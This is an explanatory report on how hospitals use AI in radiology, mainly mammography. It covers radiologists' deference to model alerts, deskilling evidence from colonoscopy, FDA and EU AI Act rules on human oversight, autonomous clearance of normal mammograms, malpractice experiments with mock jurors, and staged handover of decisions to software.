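The eight might be clots that the radiologist wrongly dismissed, which would make nearly a third of these rejections mistakes, or new clots that formed in the meantime. Patients who come back for another scan are likely to be those whose symptoms continued, so the share of mistakes among all rejected flags is probably lower. A small clot can also dissolve before the second scan, so the 17 clear scans don't prove that the radiologist was right.

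Cases in which only the radiologist had seen a clot are just as hard to judge. In these cases, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 54% of the second scans. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have worked, since doctors give blood thinners to patients with a diagnosed clot.

Experts could settle whether radiologists were learning or deferring to the model by re-reading a sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the first radiologist's conclusion or the model's output. The flags radiologists accepted in later years should be as reliable as the early ones if they were learning, but more should turn out to be false if they were deferring. Death rates did not change noticeably after the model was adopted, but they are too crude to reveal a few wrong diagnoses among thousands of scans.

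### Moving patients up the queue

The lung-clot model also moved flagged scans to the top of the radiologists' list, but this seems to have achieved little. The typical radiologist had already opened the scan when the alert arrived in 99.7% of cases. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosing a clot was 3.2 hours before the model and 3.6 hours with it.

Maggie Chung's San Francisco programme, described earlier, had more success because its patients faced a much longer queue. It offered same-day appointments to the one woman in eight whom Mirai flagged and left the decisions to doctors. Among women found to have cancer, the wait for a biopsy fell from over two months to under ten days.

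The same-day appointment accounts for most of the time saved, and a clinic with enough staff could offer one to everyone. When places are limited, the clinic can use Mirai to select who gets them. Mirai is more useful when a larger share of the cancers is among the eighth of women it flags, but it can be wrong about individual women and still be useful. A flagged woman without cancer spends longer at the hospital that day, and an unflagged woman with cancer still has her mammogram read as usual.

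That makes offering same-day places a fairly safe decision to leave to a model, with two reservations. Fewer than one in five of the flagged women accepted the offer, and women who can stay at short notice may also be better at getting a prompt biopsy without it. If the same-day places come out of the clinic's ordinary capacity, other women will wait longer, including those whose cancer the model scored low.

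### Do doctors lose skill?

The safety of a decision aid depends on the doctor who checks it, so it matters whether using one makes doctors worse at working alone. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark possible growths on the screen during the procedure.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due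 to chance.

Other explanations are more plausible. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, and that the heavier workload could have made doctors less thorough. There may also be a selection problem, as in PRAIM. The totals imply that doctors used AI for 734 patients in the second period. If they tended to use it for patients who seemed more likely to have growths, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find.

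According to HMP Global Learning Network, the link with AI remained after Budzyń's team adjusted for some differences between patients, including age and sex, with an odds ratio of 0.69. But *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that changes over time, season and the mix of patients could still account for the result. Budzyń's team concluded only that AI "might" reduce detection.

A Norwegian trial tested the idea more directly. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

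| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That rules out a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. But the Polish interval reaches 0.89, so a smaller loss would fit both studies.

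The Norwegian result is reassuring but has its own weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it, in which case they were unlikely to lose their skill. The Polish doctors also kept using AI for other patients, and switching back and forth may affect attention differently from giving it up.

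AI might even help doctors learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so the difference could easily be due to the individual doctors rather than the training.

Radiology has no comparable study yet. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish colonoscopy data. In Lehman and colleagues' older data, a subgroup of 107 radiologists used CAD for a median of 93% of their mammograms and still had a sensitivity of 89.6% without it. That doesn't look like lost skill, but CAD was easy to ignore, and radiologists may rely more on a program that is usually right.

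One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre warns that a biased AI without supervision could repeat its errors on a huge scale. The warning answers people who may not mind a loss of skill if the AI more than makes up for it, a view the expert sums up as "who cares if more cancer is identified". It is strongest for decision aids, because a radiologist who can no longer read images well alone can't catch the software's mistakes, so the software in effect makes the decision even though the hospital never chose to let it.

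Hospitals could find out whether this is happening by hiding the model's output for a small random share of mammograms and tracking from year to year how well radiologists read them. Screening programmes with double reading could do this at little risk by letting the second radiologist use the model as usual. Random selection would also avoid a weakness of both PRAIM and the Polish study, where doctors' own choices may have determined which patients went without AI.

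## Law, liability and what patients and doctors want

The maker of a mammography program has to state what the program is for, and regulators judge the evidence against that purpose. A hospital therefore isn't free to use the program however it likes. The same score could be used to sort a list of mammograms, advise a radiologist or clear a mammogram that nobody has read, but permission for sorting doesn't extend to clearing mammograms unread.

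### How the FDA divides imaging software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts this software by task. The rule numbers in the table come from Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

| Type | What the software does | Federal rule (21 CFR) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (CADe) | Marks places that may be abnormal | 892.2070 |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | Scores a finding the radiologist has selected | 892.2060 |
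| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Does both | 892.2090 |
| Triage (CADt) | Moves suspicious scans up the list or sends an alert | 892.2080 |

IAIA-BL would belong in the second row, because a radiologist marks the mass before the model scores it. The FDA says detection and diagnosis need different tests. That makes sense, because a program good at finding lesions on a whole mammogram may be poor at judging one that somebody has already found.

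All four types leave the diagnosis to a clinician. The first program to make the diagnosis itself was IDx-DR, which checks images of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 through its De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, patients in primary care get a result that no clinician has interpreted.

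The FDA has cleared cmTriage, a triage program for breast screening. CureMetrix says it helps radiologists prioritise cases that "may require immediate attention", according to AuntMinnie's *CureMetrix wins FDA nod for mammo AI triage software*. A practice can also send suspicious cases to its most senior radiologist. On that description, the software reorders the list, and a radiologist still reads the mammograms at the bottom.

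AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction* describes another breast product, software that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a screening mammogram. The radiologist interprets the mammogram without it, and the clinic can give the woman her risk as a percentage. Clairity's founder, Connie Lehman, led the 2015 study that found no benefit from CAD.

Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, petitioned the FDA to drop its review of new products in the four categories under certain conditions. The company argued that radiologists would readily notice if a program became less safe, because they look at the same images. The FDA refused in April 2026, replying that a doctor reading a screening mammogram can't be certain whether an alarm is correct until the woman has had a biopsy. A wrong all-clear is even harder to notice, since no biopsy follows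 it.

The FDA also said that over several years it had put every application for one category of these programs on hold, even though many of the companies already had an authorised product. Its reasons included poor test methods or results. So the regulator was unwilling to accept the radiologist's judgement or the maker's record as a substitute for testing.

### When a decision aid escapes review

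US law exempts some software from the device rules if it only supports a professional's decision. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, explains the four conditions, all of which a program must meet:

- It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory test or sensor.
- It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results or a radiologist's report.
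- It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The last condition is close to a legal definition of a decision aid. The FDA recommends that makers meet it by explaining in plain language what information the software uses, how they developed and tested it, and what is unusual or missing in a particular patient's data. Software for urgent decisions can't qualify, because the doctor wouldn't have time to check the recommendation.

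Any program that reads a mammogram fails the first condition, even if it explains its output, so IAIA-BL's prototypes and heat maps couldn't exempt it. The Duke team's 2005 program might have had a better chance, because it used a radiologist's description of the mass instead of the image. But it returned a likelihood ratio without showing how it was calculated, so the program would probably have failed the last condition.

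The guidance gives a similar example of a program that takes information from a woman's records, including her latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but they don't adequately disclose which information it uses or which factors influenced the recommendation. The FDA therefore treats it as a device. Explanations can have legal value for this kind of software, even though the evidence that they improve doctors' decisions is weak.

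The exemption depends on how the maker intends doctors to use the software, but doctors may rely on it far more than the maker intends. The FDA reasons that automation bias gets worse when a decision is urgent. Biopsy decisions are seldom urgent, but the mammography readers in the experiments described earlier still followed wrong advice.

### Europe's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these include most medical AI, because the category covers any device that an outside body must assess before sale. The duty was due to take effect for medical devices in August 2027. An amending law published in July 2026 postponed it to August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

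The text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively. Where appropriate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case
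- stop the system safely.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, so a hospital could comply without having someone check every mammogram, provided that its oversight suits the risk. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must usually confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it.

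Compliance with human oversight requirements will be hard to judge. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists abilities that overseers should have, including knowing when not to use an output. A hospital can give radiologists an override button and a lecture on automation bias without finding out whether they catch the software's mistakes. Experiments with planted errors could test this directly, using the hospital's own radiologists and software.

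The duty is currently due to apply from August 2028, but it may also change before then. On December 3, 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee adopted a position on reforming the rules for medical devices. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove duplicate requirements in the AI Act and the device rules, and to have the European Commission write rules specifically for medical AI. The committee still wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices.

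### A European licence to clear mammograms

In 2026, the German company Vara obtained European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist must read each of the remaining mammograms. The Next Web reports that this is the world's first such clearance for breast screening. The certification covers only organised screening, so the software can't clear a woman who has come to a clinic with a lump, and it is not permitted to decide on biopsies. National screening guidelines still determine whether a programme may use the software.

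The company's main evidence is PRAIM, but The Next Web points out that the study tested AI-supported reading, not autonomous triage. The study's only evidence on clearing mammograms without a reader is the calculation described earlier, in which the software would have missed 20 cancers.

Vara says its monitoring system, ATMON, provides the continuous oversight that the AI Act requires. ATMON tracks changes in mammography machines, daily performance, recalls and cancers found at each site. If the figures move outside set limits, it returns the site to full reading by radiologists. MedTech Dive reports that Vara credits ATMON with helping it obtain the certification. Vara sells the software, so it has an interest in this kind of oversight being accepted as sufficient.

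Monitoring a site can reveal problems that no radiologist would notice in a single case, but a site could need most of a year to establish that its cancer detection rate had fallen by a fifth. Sites in PRAIM screened about 1,900 women a month on average. At 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, a site would need about eight months to find 100 cancers. If it found only 80 in that time, chance alone would produce a shortfall that large about one time in 40.

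Even that would not catch the most important error here, because if the software began to clear twice as many cancers as in PRAIM, the site would find only about 1% fewer cancers overall. A rise in interval cancers might eventually reveal the problem, but only after women had developed symptoms. Radiologists could find out sooner by reading a random sample of the mammograms the software had cleared. ATMON's equipment checks may also give an earlier warning, but only of errors the equipment causes.

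### Whom mock jurors blame

Radiologists may worry more about lawsuits than about the device rules that determine what makers can sell. In 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how jurors might react to AI evidence. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the two invented cases they used. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

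The 1,334 participants were US adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had also missed the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

Participants were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if the AI had detected it than if the AI had missed it too. AZmed, which sells imaging AI, reports that 72.9% found against the radiologist when the AI had detected the abnormality. According to the podcast Code & Cure, the protection from agreeing with a mistaken AI is small. Ignoring a correct alarm therefore increases a radiologist's risk of blame more than sharing the AI's mistake reduces it.

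AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors were more lenient towards radiologists who had disagreed with the AI when they were told its error rates. In PRAIM, only about one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. Jurors who knew this, rather than assuming that the software is nearly always right, might better understand why a careful radiologist had dismissed an alert.

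A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's way of working also matters. Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, leaving a patient with permanent brain damage. The radiologist had reviewed the scan once in one version and twice in the other, with the same mistake and harm in both. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care after a single review, compared with 53% after two.

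A second review usually means that a radiologist reads the scan first without the AI and then again with its output. Jurors seem to take this as a sign that the radiologist was careful. But when radiologists in the Milan experiment formed an opinion before seeing the AI's recommendation, wrong recommendations swayed them almost as often as when they hadn't. A hospital that adopts second reviews to protect its doctors in court can't assume that they also protect patients.

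Hospitals may well adopt it for that reason. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of the follow-up, said in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that such results could help hospitals decide whether to buy an AI product, which workflow to require and whether to settle a case.

These experiments show how people react to short written cases. In a real trial, jurors hear expert witnesses, discuss the evidence and follow a judge's instructions, all of which could make the AI's output matter more or less. The cases also involved brain and chest scans, not mammograms. Radiologists may still start practising more cautiously without proof that juries behave this way.

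### From fear of a lawsuit to a biopsy

This fear could lower the threshold for a biopsy. If a missed cancer does as much harm as 49 needless biopsies, the threshold is a 2% chance of cancer. A radiologist who expects extra blame for missing a cancer that the AI flagged will treat that miss as worse than 49 needless biopsies. The table assumes that the usual 49 already includes ordinary worry about being sued.

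| Situation | Needless biopsies that equal one miss | Biopsy threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49 | 2.0% |
| AI flagged the lesion, and fear adds half to the harm of a miss | 73.5 | 1.3% |
| AI flagged the lesion, and fear doubles the harm of a miss | 98 | 1.0% |
| AI cleared the lesion | 49 | 2.0% |

The threshold stays at 2% in the last row because the AI's agreement seems to give the radiologist little protection. The radiologist therefore recommends a biopsy more readily after an alarm, but no less readily after an all-clear. Most of the extra biopsies would be of lesions that the AI flags as suspicious and the radiologist considers harmless, which is where the radiologist's own judgement is supposed to be useful.

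None of the studies described here measured this effect on biopsies. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention fear of liability only as one possible reason why radiologists agreed with the lung-clot model. The jury experiments tested only missed abnormalities. A woman who has a needless biopsy is harmed too, but a radiologist may think her much less likely to sue.

The women in Lars Grimm's survey preferred biopsy, so a radiologist who recommends one mainly out of fear may feel that the patient wants it anyway. But because those women overestimated their risk, a doctor should explain the actual risk before treating such a preference as a reason for biopsy.

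If a hospital wants a model to reduce benign biopsies, it has to address this fear as well as the model's accuracy. It could keep records of the model's error rates that a court could later see, and adopt a written policy on when a reassuring score justifies waiting. The policy would protect radiologists who follow it, but it would also make the model more of a decision-maker, because radiologists who departed from the score would take a legal risk.

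### Does someone have to answer for the decision?

One argument for leaving the decision to a radiologist is about responsibility more than accuracy. A woman whose cancer was missed can ask the radiologist for an explanation, report them to a licensing board or sue them, but she can't do any of this with software. Radiologists also have a reason to take care because they know they could be held responsible.

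The usual objection is that the radiologist may be responsible in name only. Suppose software gives a mammogram a very low risk score and marks nothing on it. The radiologist has many more to read, expects to find nothing in such cases and spends about 40 seconds on this one. If the radiologist misses a faint cancer, they take the blame for a decision the software had largely made. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

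An AI regulation expert interviewed in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* has similar doubts, warning that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result. If the human check is poor, the patient may be worse off than if nobody had claimed to be checking, because the hospital has less reason to look for other safeguards.

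Defenders of human oversight can point out that radiologists do overrule software. In PRAIM, they rejected about half the alerts, and in MASAI, they declined to recall 301 of the 490 women the software rated most at risk. But in all these cases, the radiologists were dismissing alarms. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers did much worse on cancers that the software had missed, and those are the errors that lead to lawsuits.

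Another reply is that hospitals should give radiologists real power to disagree with the software. Radiologists would need enough time to do so, regular practice on cases the software gets wrong, and no penalty for falling behind because they checked carefully. This would answer the objection in hospitals that do it, but it would also use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

A third possibility is to let the software decide but make the hospital or the software's maker responsible for the decision. A hospital could accept responsibility for every mammogram its software clears, and the maker could agree by contract to cover the cost of the software's errors. The patient would still have someone to hold to account. But she might find it harder to get a clear explanation, and a large company may be harder to sue than a local radiologist. The hospital could make the decision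 easier to explain by naming the person who approved the software's threshold for clearing a mammogram and publishing the evidence for it.

The argument from responsibility is therefore stronger for biopsies than for low-risk screening mammograms. A radiologist who recommends a biopsy can reasonably answer for that advice, having examined the lesion closely and being able to learn the woman's history and explain to her why waiting would be riskier. For a mammogram with a very low risk score, a hospital that monitors its software and accepts liability may offer more accountability than a radiologist who signs off in a hurry.

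### The dispute over Mitchell Katz's remark

Money also influences the role hospitals choose for AI. Mitchell Katz, head of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the US, spoke about this on March 25, 2026, at a panel hosted by Crain's New York Business. *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". Katz added that doing so depended on taking on the "regulatory challenge".

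Katz was thinking of mammograms and X-rays. According to Tech Newsday's *NYC hospital chief says AI could take over some radiology work* (2026), AI would read each scan first, and a radiologist would look only if something seemed abnormal. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system* reports that he saw this as a way to spend less on radiologists, who have become more expensive as demand for imaging has grown.

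For mammography, the safety of this plan depends on what counts as abnormal. The MASAI results at the safety check allow a rough estimate. If the software had cleared mammograms scoring 1 to 7, radiologists would have skipped 76% of all mammograms, and the programme would have missed 6 of the 244 cancers found, or 2.5%. If radiologists had read only mammograms scoring 10, they would have skipped 92% but missed 36 cancers, or 15%. Letting software clear mammograms that are "clearly normal", as Vara's certificate allows, is much safer than sending radiologists only the most suspicious ones.

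Katz's plan would also leave the decision about a biopsy with radiologists, since they would see every woman whose mammogram the software flagged as abnormal, but it would need fewer of them. Other X-rays differ from screening mammograms because hospitals take them for many reasons, and disease is often much more common in them than cancer is at screening.

*Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now* reports that some radiologists called the idea of replacing them "dangerous" and "naive". It also cites Stanford researchers who found that AI imaging tools can invent diagnoses for X-rays they have never analysed. That fault is alarming, but a hospital can test for it before buying a tool, so it is a reason to reject particular tools rather than all automation.

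AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health service, called the suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful at a conference in April. Brunner knows the kind of hospital Katz runs because he once reported to Katz's deputy in Los Angeles. Hu (2026), a radiology resident in British Columbia who has spent ten years as an AI research engineer, expects human doctors to keep a central role for the next 10 to 20 years.

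The AuntMinnie opinion piece *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* argues that replacing radiologists with AI would move the risk to patients. It acknowledges that the savings may be attractive and says about half of US radiologists already use AI in some way. The piece appears to come from Rad AI, a company that sells software to radiologists and would lose customers if hospitals employed fewer of them.

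Most people in this dispute have something at stake. Katz has to pay for radiologists, radiologists earn their living from reading scans, and AI companies want to assist radiologists or replace some of them. That doesn't make any of them wrong, but Katz's critics would have a stronger case if they said which mammograms they think AI can't safely clear, and so would Katz if he said how many missed cancers he would accept for the savings.

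### Utah's gradual handover

Another way to decide how much power to give software is to start with full supervision and relax it in stages, as a pilot in Utah does. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that can prescribe acne treatment to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI chooses from a short list of skin treatments.

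| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a sample every week |

The software is a decision aid for the first 100 patients and a decision-maker from the 101st on, when a doctor can discover a mistake only after it happens. That seems reasonable for an acne cream, because a patient who gets a rash can usually stop using it and ask for help, and the short list limits how bad a choice the software can make.

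The numbers would be much less reassuring for biopsies. If a physician found no serious mistake in the first 100 cases, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 3.6%, and after 500 cases it could still be as high as 0.7%. If software cancelled biopsies for 100 women with an average cancer risk of 2%, about two of them would have cancer, and a radiologist who reviewed the same images might agree with cancelling both of their biopsies.

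A clinic that wanted to copy Utah would therefore need a different first stage. It could record the software's decisions but still biopsy every woman, and compare the decisions with pathology. It would have evidence that the cancer risk among cleared lesions is below 2% only after several hundred lesions, with at least 183 cleared and no cancer among them. It could then begin to cancel biopsies, with a follow-up scan for every woman whose biopsy was cancelled. A later stage could not safely reduce those scans to a weekly sample.
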